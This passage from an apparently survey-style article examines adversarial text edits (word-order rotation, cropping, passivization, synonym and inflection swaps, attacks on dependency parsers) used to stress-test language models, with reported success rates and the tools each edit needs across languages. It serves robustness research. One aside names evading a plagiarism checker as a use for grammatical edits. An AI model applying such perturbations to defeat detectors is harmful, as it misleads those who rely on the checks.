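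Şahin and Steedman knew that rotation produces some ungrammatical sentences, and treated them as noise. This is reasonable for training data, where a few bad sentences among many do little harm. In an adversarial test, however, the bad sentences are the most likely to make the model fail, and the tester would count each failure as a successful attack. A tester would therefore have to limit rotation to the word orders that the language allows, an improvement Şahin and Steedman suggest.

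Cropping has a different problem, because it removes information. The remaining words keep their parts of speech, which is enough for training a tagger, but the answer to a question about the sentence can change. *Simple is Better! Lightweight Data Augmentation for Low Resource Slot Filling* (2020) applied both edits to requests to a digital assistant. Cropping *me* from *show me the cheapest flight from atlanta to san francisco* doesn't change the request, but cropping the destination would, and a model that then returned different flights would be right.

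### Paraphrasing into a template

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) replaced hand-written rules with a neural network that takes a sentence and a target pattern and generates a paraphrase with that pattern. The patterns come from constituency parses, which divide a sentence into nested phrases, whereas dependency trees link single words. One pattern might be a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. With that pattern, *The waiter ignored the guests because he was tired* would become *Because he was tired, the waiter ignored the guests*.

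To learn this, the network needs a very large number of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different structures. The researchers produced these pairs by back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence into another language and back. The result often has different wording. A parser then labelled the structures. Applying this method to a new language would require good translation in both directions, a parser and a great deal of text.

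The paraphrases broke 41.8% of the examples in SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 33.8% in SICK, where a model classifies how two sentences relate. But human judges accepted only about 77% of the paraphrases. Many failures came from templates that did not suit the sentence. For example, *The waiter ignored the guests* contains nothing that could fill a subordinate clause, so a network that has to produce one must add content that is not in the original.

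Paraphrasing usually changes some words as well as the structure, so when a model fails, the tester cannot tell which change caused the failure. Rule-based edits are better for testing the effect of structure because they keep nearly all the content words.

### How much structure matters to recent models

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It compares how changes in wording and changes in sentence structure affect 23 models, from the tiny Gemma-3-270m to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, smaller commercial models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. The tests were MMLU (about 15,900 multiple-choice questions), a sample of 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and AMEGA (135 open questions about medical cases), which uses a language model to grade answers against clinical guidelines.

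For the structural edits, Kostić and colleagues first parsed each sentence with spaCy, a widely used language toolkit. A set of rules then checked which edits were possible. There were eight edits, in four pairs that undo each other (the example sentences here are new):

| Edit | Example | What the parse must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | *Ann saw Tom* → *Tom was seen by Ann* | A subject other than *it*, a direct object, and a main verb other than *have* |
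| Passive to active | The reverse | A passive subject, a passive auxiliary and a *by* phrase |
| Extraposition | *That he left is odd* → *It is odd that he left* | A clause as the subject |
| Reverse extraposition | The reverse | *It* as the subject, and a clause as a complement |
| Wh-movement | *You saw whom?* → *Whom did you see?* | A question word that is not the subject, and a subject before any auxiliary |
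| Reverse wh-movement | The reverse | A question word that is not the subject, and an auxiliary before the subject |
| Dative alternation | *She gave him a book* → *She gave a book to him* | A direct object and an indirect object without a preposition |
| Prepositional dative alternation | The reverse | A direct object and an indirect object with a preposition |

Excluding *have* prevented sentences such as *Two stations are had by the town*. If several edits were possible, the program picked one at random. It changed only the main clause.

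The program passed the original sentence, the name of the edit and the phrases from the parse to a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, which wrote the new sentence. The model supplied the participles, auxiliaries and pronoun forms, so Kostić and colleagues needed a parser but no separate inflector. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) used a prompt that leaves even more of the work to a language model. The model must switch the sentence between active and passive, keep tense, names, numbers and the scope of negation, and mark the sentence "not applicable" if the switch is impossible. The output must be in English.

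For comparison, Llama also replaced words with synonyms throughout each question. The table shows the average drop in score over all 23 models, and how well the ranking of the models survived:

| Test | Drop, synonyms | Drop, structure | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
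| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Structural edits lowered scores less than synonyms did on all three tests. On MMLU, the drop from structural edits was statistically significant for 19 of the 23 models but never exceeded 2.4 points. On AMEGA, it was significant for only five models, and another five scored slightly higher after the edits. The two smallest Gemma models were an exception on SQuAD, where they lost more to structural edits than to synonyms.

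Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, partly because the synonym edits changed much more of the text. They applied to the whole question and its answer options, while the structural edits applied only to main clauses that met one of the conditions. Some synonyms also damaged the questions. In one published example, the correct answer about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. The structural version of the same question kept every term, and its wording, "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?", was clumsy but clear. The paper reports no human check of either kind of edit.

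The ranking figures are values of Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number of pairs that changed order. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so, ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.99 means about one pair changed order, and 0.87 means about 16 did. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD after the structural edits. Kostić and colleagues counted rankings as moderately equivalent only if they could be confident that $\tau$ was above 0.8. The structural edits failed this test on SQuAD and AMEGA because the confidence intervals extended down to 0.75.

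On SQuAD, the edits that caused smaller drops in scores changed the ranking more. Part of the reason is probably that seven of the models had original F1 scores between 88.9 and 90.7, so small differences in how much each one lost were enough to reorder them. SQuAD and AMEGA also have far fewer questions than MMLU, so chance has a larger effect on their results.

Under structural attacks, larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.72 between size and points lost) but fewer on SQuAD (−0.79). The smallest models had few points to lose on MMLU. Gemma-3-270m started at 13.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. As a share of its original score, GPT-OSS-120b lost 2.8%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.4%.

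Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, also measured how often the answer changed, which an average score can hide. They edited 1,000 questions from CLOTH, a set of English fill-in-the-blank exercises written by teachers. They switched between active and passive, inserted relative clauses and reordered adjuncts (optional phrases such as *in the morning*), keeping the correct answer the same. They used this test to evaluate a defence, which adds a branch to a language model that reads a constituency parse of the question. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2024:

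| Version of the model | Original questions | Edited questions | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.2% | 72.3% | 91.9% |
| Extra training, no parses | 78.5% | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Parses, trained in one stage | 80.1% | 79.0% | 94.2% |
| Parses, trained in three stages | 81.7% | 80.4% | 98.3% |

The unmodified model lost 3.9 points of accuracy but changed its answer to 8.1% of the questions, so some of these changes must have turned a wrong answer into a right one or another wrong one. The attack success rate must be between about 5% and 8%, given the figures in the table.

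The defence depends heavily on the quality of the parses. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smallest version of their parser and tested the result on BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. The model scored 83.1% with the strong parser but only 78.3% with the weak one, below the 80.9% it reached after extra training without parses. Even the weak parser was trained on a large English treebank, so in a language with a poor parser, a model could easily do worse with this defence than without it.

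Exam questions contain familiar words, and a model can often guess who did what from those words alone. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) removed this help in two experiments by using the invented verb *blorked* with nouns that made its meaning hard or impossible to guess. People were about equally accurate on active and passive test sentences, while the language models were reliably less accurate on the passives. The small drops on MMLU therefore show only that the difference between active and passive seldom matters in that kind of question, not that models treat the two structures as equivalent.

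### Attacks on the parser itself

An attack on a parser is meant to change a sentence's words without changing its correct tree. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) replaced words with others of the same part of speech that the language model BERT suggested from the context. In one sentence about financial markets, changing *stock* to *exchange* caused four mistakes in the parser's tree. An attack counted as successful if it caused any new mistake away from the replaced words. When up to 15% of the words could be replaced, attacks succeeded on 77% of sentences in the white-box setting and 51% in the black-box setting.

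Three human judges then looked at samples of the edited sentences and found that 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box ones had kept their original structure. In the rest, the edit had changed the structure, so the parser's new tree may have been correct.

In *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) found further problems with the earlier attack. For example, it changed *had spent* to *were spent*, producing *Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison*. They drew candidate replacements from more sources, including synonym lists, and added filters to remove bad ones. The table shows the effect of adding each filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and the original sentences had a perplexity of 128.

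| Filters in use | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% | 326 |
| + similar meaning | 75% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 255 |
| + limit on perplexity | 44% | 140 |

With all four filters, the attack succeeded less often than the earlier black-box attack, which had a 51% success rate. But judges found the structure intact in 85% of its examples, and preferred them for fluency over the earlier ones in 80% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier successes came from invalid sentences.

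The parser was the same in every row of the table, but the attack's measured success rate halved as the filters became stricter. Each filter needs its own software: a tagger, word embeddings that group synonyms, a grammar checker and a language model. A tester with only the tagger would have reported a success rate of 89%.

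## What counts as a valid edit

Synonym attacks depend on their filters just as much as the parser attack did. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tightened TextFooler's filters until human judges agreed, on average, that its edits kept the meaning. Against a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% with the same model and search. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester says which edits count as valid, and the literature mixes two standards.

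### Two standards

The strict standard requires the edited sentence to be grammatical and mean the same as the original. Some uses call for this. For example, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs the essay to stay grammatical.

Under the plausible-error standard, the edited sentence may be ungrammatical if a learner or dialect speaker would plausibly write it and readers still understand it. Tan and colleagues describe the MORPHEUS examples as "not perfectly grammatical" but plausible. The attack imitates learners and dialect speakers, so requiring perfect grammar would have defeated its purpose.

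| Attack | Standard it aims for | How well the edits meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | Strict | Often badly: judges gave an average of 3.3 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, where 4 means "agree" |
| Active to passive | Strict | Well, if the parse and the word forms are right |
| Paraphrase into a template | Strict | Judges accepted about 77% |
| Rotation | Strict | Only in languages with flexible word order, and only for the orders they allow |
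| MORPHEUS | Plausible-error | Raters found most edits plausible and understandable |
| Rewriting as learner English (Trans-EnV) | Plausible-error | About one in six accepted rewrites changed the meaning |
| Misspellings | Plausible-error, for typists | Well, if readers can recover the word |
| Replacing every word with its lemma | Neither | – |

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a study in which 378 people judged texts from nine English word-replacement attacks. The participants disagreed with the recorded class for 28% of the edited reviews, but also for 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

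### Hard cases

The Russian sentence *Trener polnost'yu podderzhal igroka* means "The coach fully supported the player". *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation* (Jayanthi and Pratapa, 2021) tested an attack on translation systems in eleven languages, and the attack changed this sentence to *Trenera polnost'yu podderzhal igrok*. The word order is the same, but *trenera* now has the form of an object and *igrok* the form of a subject, so the player supports the coach. The system translated this as "The coach was fully supported by the player". That translation is correct, but it loses points because it differs from the translation of the original sentence.

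The edited sentence is correct Russian, but it fails both standards because readers would understand something different. A smaller edit, *Trener polnost'yu podderzhal igrok*, does better. It is ungrammatical because both nouns are in the subject form, but a learner might well write it, and a reader would probably take the first noun as the subject.

Unlike swapping the nouns' endings, moving the nouns in a Russian sentence can leave its basic meaning unchanged. *Igroka polnost'yu podderzhal trener* still means that the coach fully supported the player, with a different emphasis. The same move in English gives *The player fully supported the coach*, which reverses the meaning. But some Russian nouns have the same form as subject and as object. In *Mat' lyubit doch'* ("The mother loves the daughter"), both nouns do, so readers rely on word order, and swapping the nouns reverses the meaning.

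Whether a change of number is valid depends more on the task. One of the edits that passed the tightened TextFooler filters turned *Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd* into *Skip the films and buy ...*. The review is negative either way, so the classifier was wrong to switch to "positive". But in the question *In which year did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize?*, changing *year* to *years* is grammatical and changes the right answer to "1903 and 1911". A test with "1903" as its stored answer would mark this as an error. In translation, nearly every change of number should change the output.

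A change of tense is harmless if the task is to label the topic. *The band plays in Leeds on Friday* and *The band played in Leeds on Friday* are both about music, but an assistant that adds upcoming concerts to a calendar should treat them differently.

An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing *why* with *wherefore* can change the correct label. Conversely, an edit used to attack a parser can be valid even if it changes the meaning, such as replacing *stock* with *exchange*, as long as the correct parse tree stays the same.

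The same edit can be an error in one language and normal in another. Changing *The boys walk* to *The boys walks* breaks an English rule. In Turkish, *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean "The boys are walking", although the verb is plural in the first and singular in the second. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* found in treebanks that when a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is singular 84% of the time in Turkish but only 1% of the time in Dutch. A tester who labelled the singular verb a learner's error would therefore be testing the model on ordinary Turkish.

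Whether an edit is valid therefore depends on the language, the grammatical feature and the task. MORPHEUS keeps the lemma and the part of speech, but this would not rule out the Russian sentence in which the player supports the coach. A Russian version would also need at least a rule against changing the case of subjects and objects, and a program that applies this rule has to identify the subjects and objects first.

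### Synonyms need the right endings too

Synonym attacks also face these problems, even though they change words rather than grammar. Dictionaries list lemmas, but in an inflected language the replacement has to take the case, number and gender of the word it replaces. In Ukrainian, *yakisna kurtka* is "a good-quality jacket". A dictionary might offer *tryvkyi* ("durable") for the adjective, but *kurtka* is feminine, so the phrase has to be *tryvka kurtka*. If the jacket is the object of the sentence, *yakisnu kurtku* becomes *tryvku kurtku*. Nouns are harder to replace because their gender is fixed, so a new noun with a different gender also requires changes to any adjectives and past-tense verbs that agree with it.

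In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) adapted two English attacks to Ukrainian. The English version of TextFooler finds synonyms using word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) adjusted to keep opposites apart. No such vectors exist for Ukrainian, and ordinary ones proved unreliable. The 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good" included "not good" and "bad".

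Mudryi and Ignatenko used a synonym dictionary with 15,000 entries instead. They removed duplicates, words that differed only in grammatical form, and any antonyms they found in a second dictionary. A program called pymorphy2 then put each synonym into the same grammatical form as the word it would replace. They kept a substitution only if a multilingual model gave the old and new sentences a similarity of at least 0.7.

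The other attack, BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from a language model that guesses a hidden word from the context. Mudryi and Ignatenko discarded guesses with non-Ukrainian characters, low probability or word vectors too far from the original's. They also discarded other inflected forms of the original word. The English version can build words from smaller pieces, but they turned this off because it rarely produced valid Ukrainian words.

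They attacked three models on three tasks: predicting the star ratings of reviews, sorting news headlines by topic, and detecting manipulation in Telegram posts. As a baseline, they replaced a single common word with its most damaging synonym. They then checked 300 replacements from each attack by hand:

| Attack | Points of accuracy lost | Good replacements | Wrong meaning | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
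| One word | 2.7–12.6 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| TextFooler | 10.6–40.3 | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6–27.0 | 39% | 58% | 3% |

Few replacements were ungrammatical, so the form matching seems to have worked. Most of the bad ones had the wrong meaning. The Ukrainian word *komanda* can mean a team or a command, and TextFooler turned a headline about Formula 1 teams into one about Formula 1 commands. Mudryi and Ignatenko write that BERT-Attack had the best replacements overall, but their counts favour TextFooler.

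The accuracy losses therefore overstate how fragile the models are. The largest loss from replacing a single word, 12.6 points, was on reviews, where 40% of the one-word replacements were good. If the same share holds among the replacements that caused errors, valid edits account for only about 5 of those points. Even some good replacements are doubtful on this task. One of the most damaging TextFooler swaps changed "good" to "not bad", which keeps a review positive but could reasonably lower its rating by a star.

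Mudryi and Ignatenko also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on edited texts that had fooled the smaller models. Its score fell by 6.9 to 15.0 points in five of the six combinations of task and attack, but by only 0.8 points on the headlines edited by TextFooler.

### Why automatic checks are not enough

A tester with thousands of edits will want software to reject the bad ones, but grammar checkers miss many inflection errors even in English. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found no errors. They put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into a wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

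Most other languages have less support. In March 2025, LanguageTool (2025) listed 8,251 pattern rules for Catalan but 675 for Breton and 66 for Belarusian. The free version covers about thirty languages, according to LanguageTool. Tamil is the only Indian language among them, and Turkish and Finnish are missing.

A model could learn to correct grammar from examples instead, but there are few to learn from. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) used essays written by native speakers and corrected by language experts. The collection has 91 training pairs for Tamil, 300 for Malayalam and about 600 each for Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) reports that even the best systems score poorly in languages with few or moderate resources. Another method checks grammar with a dependency parse and rules drawn from treebanks, but *MultiBLiMP 1.0* points out that this requires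 a good parser for each language.

Testers usually check whether an edit preserves meaning by comparing sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent each sentence. This works badly for inflection because the original and edited sentences share almost all their words. When Chiang and Lee replaced words in English sentences, other forms of the same word gave the highest similarity, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. A stricter similarity threshold therefore tends to keep wrong verb forms and reject real synonyms. The grammar checker then misses many of the wrong forms, which is why the tightened TextFooler, an attack that aims for the strict standard, often produces ungrammatical sentences. The Russian sentences about the coach and player would probably pass both checks because they have the same lemmas in the same order and neither contains an error.

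The right threshold also has to come from human ratings. Morris and colleagues needed 0.98 in English before judges agreed that the meaning was intact, while the Ukrainian study used 0.7. The two studies used different embedding models, so the numbers are not comparable, and a tester in a new language cannot copy either one.

An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, could in principle do better. The tester would use it to check whether each version of a sentence follows from the other. The coach and player sentences should fail this check. But entailment models are themselves vulnerable to inflection errors, as BERT's drop in performance on MultiNLI under MORPHEUS showed. Training one also takes many labelled sentence pairs, and most languages have almost no labelled data.

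The remaining option is to ask a large language model to judge the edits. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked whether the answers were correct. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was worst in low-resource languages. This measure exaggerates the problem when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers but scored only 0.14 for agreement. Fu and Liu also gave the models only correct answers, so the study does not show how often the models would have accepted a bad one, which is a more serious gap for a tester. The models are also old, and newer ones may well do better.

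*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on model judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 trusted the judge too much or relied on a single model.

### What native speakers cost

Paying people to check edits is cheap in English. Tan and colleagues paid crowd workers at least $12 an hour and allowed 20 to 25 seconds per rating. At that rate, three ratings for each of 1,000 edits would cost about $250. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked more detailed questions and paid £3 for a questionnaire with nine edited texts. At that rate, the same 3,000 ratings would cost about £1,000. Neither figure includes platform fees or the time spent writing instructions and screening workers.

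The harder problem in a low-resource language is finding raters. Tan and colleagues could restrict their task to workers who had completed more than 10,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and few languages are likely to have a pool of such workers. Human ratings of edits do exist for eight languages and are covered in the section on testing without the missing tools. The plausible-error standard also needs raters who know how learners or dialect speakers write, since a native speaker of the standard language may reject a sentence that is normal in a dialect.

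People also cannot rate every candidate in a search that tries thousands, so they usually see only the edits that made the model fail. If an attack succeeds on 40% of sentences and raters accept half of those edits, the tester has valid failures on 20% of sentences. The true rate may be higher, because where raters rejected the edit, the search might have found a valid one if it had continued.

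## The tools each edit needs, and which languages have them

A program has to produce an edit before raters can judge it. Some edits need no linguistic software, while others need a parser, an analyser and an inflector, run one after the other. In this table, "yes" means that the edit requires the tool.

| Edit | Tagger | Analyser | Inflector or inflection table | Parser | What a validity check must confirm |
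|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | No | No | No | No | Readers can recover the word |
| Other form of the same word | Yes | Yes | Yes | In languages with case endings | Who did what to whom is unchanged |
| Synonym | Usually | In inflected languages | In inflected languages | No | The meaning is the same and the endings agree |
| Cropping | No | No | No | Yes | The answer does not depend on the missing phrase |
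| Rotation | No | No | No | Yes | The language allows the new order |
| Active to passive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The roles are intact and the verb form is right |
| Paraphrase into a template | No | No | No | Yes | The network added and dropped nothing |
| Word swap to attack a parser | Yes | No | No | Yes, as the target | The correct tree is unchanged |

Many parsers also take a tagger's output as input, so in practice a "yes" for the parser often means a tagger too.

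Testers therefore can't make the passive edit in a language that has a parser but no inflector. In a language with inflection tables but no parser, they can't automatically exclude edits like the Russian one that made the player support the coach.

### How many languages have a treebank or an inflection table

The latest release of Universal Dependencies, version 2.18 from May 2026, contains 2.3 million sentences and 38.2 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). The project's *Languages* lists about 350 treebanks in about 190 languages. Its *UD release checklist for the task force* gave November 2026 as the expected date of the next release, but in late November the project still listed 2.18 as current. It also described treebanks for a few languages that have none in 2.18, such as Bonan and Daur, two Mongolic languages of China.

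The 190 languages with a UD treebank equal fewer than 3% of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. The true share is lower still, because the 190 include the extinct languages Hittite and Akkadian, and mixtures such as Turkish-German. Some widely spoken languages, including Swahili and Somali, are on the project's list but have no treebank.

Treebank coverage has grown quickly from a low base. According to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*, the first release in January 2015 had 10 languages. The November 2025 release had 186 languages, up by 18 from a year earlier. At that rate, reaching all 7,000 languages would take more than 350 years.

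UniMorph, the main collection of inflection tables, covers a similar number of languages. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) has 182 languages and 122 million inflected forms. UniMorph had 197 public repositories in May 2026, but some hold software, so this doesn't mean that 15 languages have been added since 2022.

The total of 122 million is misleading, because one language supplies about two-fifths of it. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, put the Czech table at about 800,000 lemmas and 50.3 million forms, and the Manx table at a single lemma with 14 forms. Here they are beside some of the languages that joined in version 4.0:

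| Language | Lemmas | Forms | Forms per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | about 800,000 | 50.3 million | 63 |
| Aymara | 3,410 | 336,341 | 99 |
| Amharic | 2,461 | 46,224 | 19 |
| Chukchi | 197 | 243 | 1.2 |
| Māori | 104 | 214 | 2.1 |
| Oromo | 92 | 2,046 | 22 |
| Plains Cree | 32 | 9,577 | 299 |
| Manx | 1 | 14 | 14 |

The Plains Cree and Chukchi tables would both be of little use to a tester. The Cree table has almost 300 forms for each word but covers only 32 words, and most test sentences will contain none of them. The Chukchi table covers 197 lemmas, but at least 151 of them have only one form, so there is no other form to swap in.

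Even large tables have odd gaps. Kodner and colleagues noticed that *happen* and *run*, two of the most common English verbs, were in version 3 of UniMorph but missing from version 4. A program that relied on version 4 could not edit either verb.

It is easy to cover many languages if accuracy does not matter. An early version of UniMorph, which a program extracted from web tables, had words from 350 languages, almost twice as many as it has now, but *UniMorph 2.0* calls that version very error-prone.

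### Twelve languages of India

The study by Ghosh and colleagues covered Assamese, Bodo, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Several of these have tens of millions of speakers or more. Their treebanks in UD 2.18 decide whether a tester can crop or rotate sentences:

| Languages | Treebanks in UD 2.18 (May 2026) | Cropping and rotation |
|---|---|---|
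| Bodo | None, and not on the project's list | Not possible with UD data |
| Kannada | None, though on the list | Not possible with UD data |
| Assamese | One, with 73 sentences | Not realistic, because the treebank is too small |
| Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam, Odia, Telugu | One each | Only if a parser proves accurate enough |
| Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil | Two each | Only if a parser proves accurate enough |
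| Hindi | Two, one of them with 1,000 sentences | Only if a parser proves accurate enough, but the best prospect of the twelve |

Treebanks outside UD may exist for any of these languages, and the number of treebanks is a poor guide to how much text they contain. One of the Hindi treebanks, described in Universal Dependencies' *UD Hindi PUD*, has 23,829 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while the Assamese one has 871.

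The Assamese treebank, new in version 2.18, has only 73 sentences, 51 of them for training, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Assamese AiW*. Fifty-three sentences come from a translation of the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the other 20 from a news article about guidelines for a religious festival. The treebank contains 53 nouns and pronouns marked as the object of a verb, but only one noun form in the instrumental case (the case for "with" or "by means of").

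*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes, 2026), a machine translation study, required at least 2,000 tokens for even rudimentary parser training. The Assamese treebank has less than half of that. Its test portion is also too small to measure a parser's accuracy reliably. It has eight sentences, or roughly 95 tokens at the treebank's average sentence length, so a single mistake would change the score by about one percentage point.

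UD lists two scripts for Punjabi, Gurmukhi and Arabic, so a tester has to make sure that the parser was trained on the script of the test sentences.

Inflectional edits need separate data. Kannada has no UD treebank, so a tester could not rotate its sentences, but could swap verb forms using UniMorph's Kannada tables, which have 85 slots per verb by Kann and colleagues' count. Assamese has a part-of-speech tagger, which can find verbs but cannot supply their other forms. *Assamese POS-Tagged Text* (Sarma, 2019) contains 8,000 sentences labelled with this tagger.

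Making sentences passive needs both a good parser and an inflector, so it is the least realistic edit for these twelve languages. Misspellings need neither and are possible in all of them. Checking the results is hard in every language, and the grammar checker LanguageTool supports only Tamil of the twelve.

### Five ways a tool can fall short

A claim that a language "has a parser" or "has morphological data" can hide quite different problems:

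- The tool does not exist. Nobody can train a Kannada parser on UD, because there is no Kannada treebank to train it on.
- The tool is too small. The Manx inflection table works correctly for its one lemma and is useless for everything else.
- The tool is inaccurate. A parser for Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, gave more than half of the words a wrong head or a wrong relation.
- The tool comes from another kind of text. A parser trained on *Alice* and one news article has seen no restaurant reviews.
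- The tool analyses forms but cannot generate them, so it can recognise *ignores* but not produce it.

The Chukchi dictionary and treebank in the translation study cover different kinds of text. The dictionary has more than 11,000 entries arranged by topic, such as animals and foods, while the treebank contains transcribed conversations. Thronson and colleagues found dictionary entries for fewer than 10% of the treebank's words, compared with more than 60% for three of the other four languages. Chukchi also builds very long words out of many parts, so a word in conversation often looks very different from its dictionary entry.

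The lack of a tool that can generate word forms is the easiest gap to miss, because an analyser and an inflector seem to contain the same knowledge. A tagger trained on a treebank can often guess an unfamiliar word's features from its ending, but an inflector has to produce exactly the right ending for that word. Some analysers can also generate forms, so checking for this first may avoid the need to build an inflector from scratch.

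### How parser errors add up

In the earlier passive-sentence example, the parser had to get four decisions right. If errors are independent, 95% accuracy on each decision makes about 81% of edits usable, while 60% accuracy makes about 13% usable.

Real parsers for small languages often score at the lower end of this range. Thronson and colleagues trained taggers and parsers for Coptic, the historical language of Egyptian Christians, and for Xibe (China), Beja (mainly Sudan), Chintang (Nepal) and Chukchi. The last column of the table shows the LAS (the share of words with the right head and relation) raised to the fourth power.

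| Language | Words in treebank | Right part of speech | Right head | Right head and relation (LAS) | Usable edits, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coptic | 60,000 | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.3% | 36% |
| Xibe | 15,000 | 93.1% | 76.3% | 69.0% | 23% |
| Beja | 11,000 | 93.3% | 79.3% | 66.0% | 19% |
| Chintang | 14,000 | 91.4% | 82.9% | 57.4% | 11% |
| Chukchi | 6,000 | 81.9% | 67.5% | 43.9% | 4% |

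The Chintang parser found the right head for 83% of words, the second-best result of the five, but often mislabeled the link. A program that has to move the verb's object can't use a word with the right head and the wrong label. The parsers were an older statistical type, because these languages have too little text for newer ones that build on pretrained models. Thronson and colleagues did not tune the parsers exhaustively, so better ones are probably possible with the same data, but bringing any of these languages close to 81% would take a very large improvement.

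Independence is only an approximation. If a parser picks the wrong root, it will usually attach the subject and the object to the wrong word too, and long or unusual sentences tend to collect several errors each. Suppose that half of the sentences are easy, with 95% of relations correct, and half are hard, with 25% correct. The average is still 60%, but the share of usable edits is now

$$\frac{0.95^4 + 0.25^4}{2} \approx 0.41$$

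which is three times the 13% from the simple calculation. Depending on how the errors cluster, an accuracy of 60% on each of the four relations is compatible with anything from 0% to 60% usable edits. An accuracy of 95% leaves only the range from 80% to 95%. So the assumption hardly matters for a good parser, while for a weak one it makes the estimate close to worthless, and the tester has to look at a sample of actual edits.

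It would also be better to measure accuracy only on the relations that the passive depends on, because LAS averages over all words, including easy ones such as articles.

### What weak parses are still good for

Thronson and colleagues wanted the parses for translation into English. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B a sentence, dictionary entries for its words and, in some versions, a dependency analysis. With only the dictionary entries, Qwen translated one Chintang sentence as an order to pull out Kalpana's hair. When it also had a manual dependency analysis, it correctly made Kalpana the one pulling, but it still got the owner of the hair wrong.

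Automatic parses improved on the dictionary alone in all five languages but never beat manual parses. They added relatively little in Chukchi, where the parser was worst. Thronson and colleagues conclude that the gap between automatic and manual parses is largest where parsing is weakest, but the relationship looks loose. The gap was very small for Beja and clearly larger for Xibe, although the Xibe parser had the slightly higher LAS.

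This is more encouraging for translation than for adversarial edits. When a parse is doubtful, a language model can also use the dictionary entries and what it has learned about sentence meaning, whereas a program that makes sentences passive relies on the parse tree alone.

### Parsing text that contains errors

Parsers learn mostly from edited text, but testers often want to use reviews, chat messages or sentences that an earlier attack has already changed. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, measured the effect of misspellings on parsers for 14 languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. They dropped, added, swapped or replaced one letter in a growing share of the content words. These are average scores for the best of their three parser types and for the tagger:

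| Content words misspelled | LAS, parser without tags | LAS, parser with part-of-speech tags | Right part of speech | Right grammatical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 77.4% | 89.8% | 83.4% |
| Half | 75.3% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| All | 70.6% | 59.2% | 77.3% | 65.7% |

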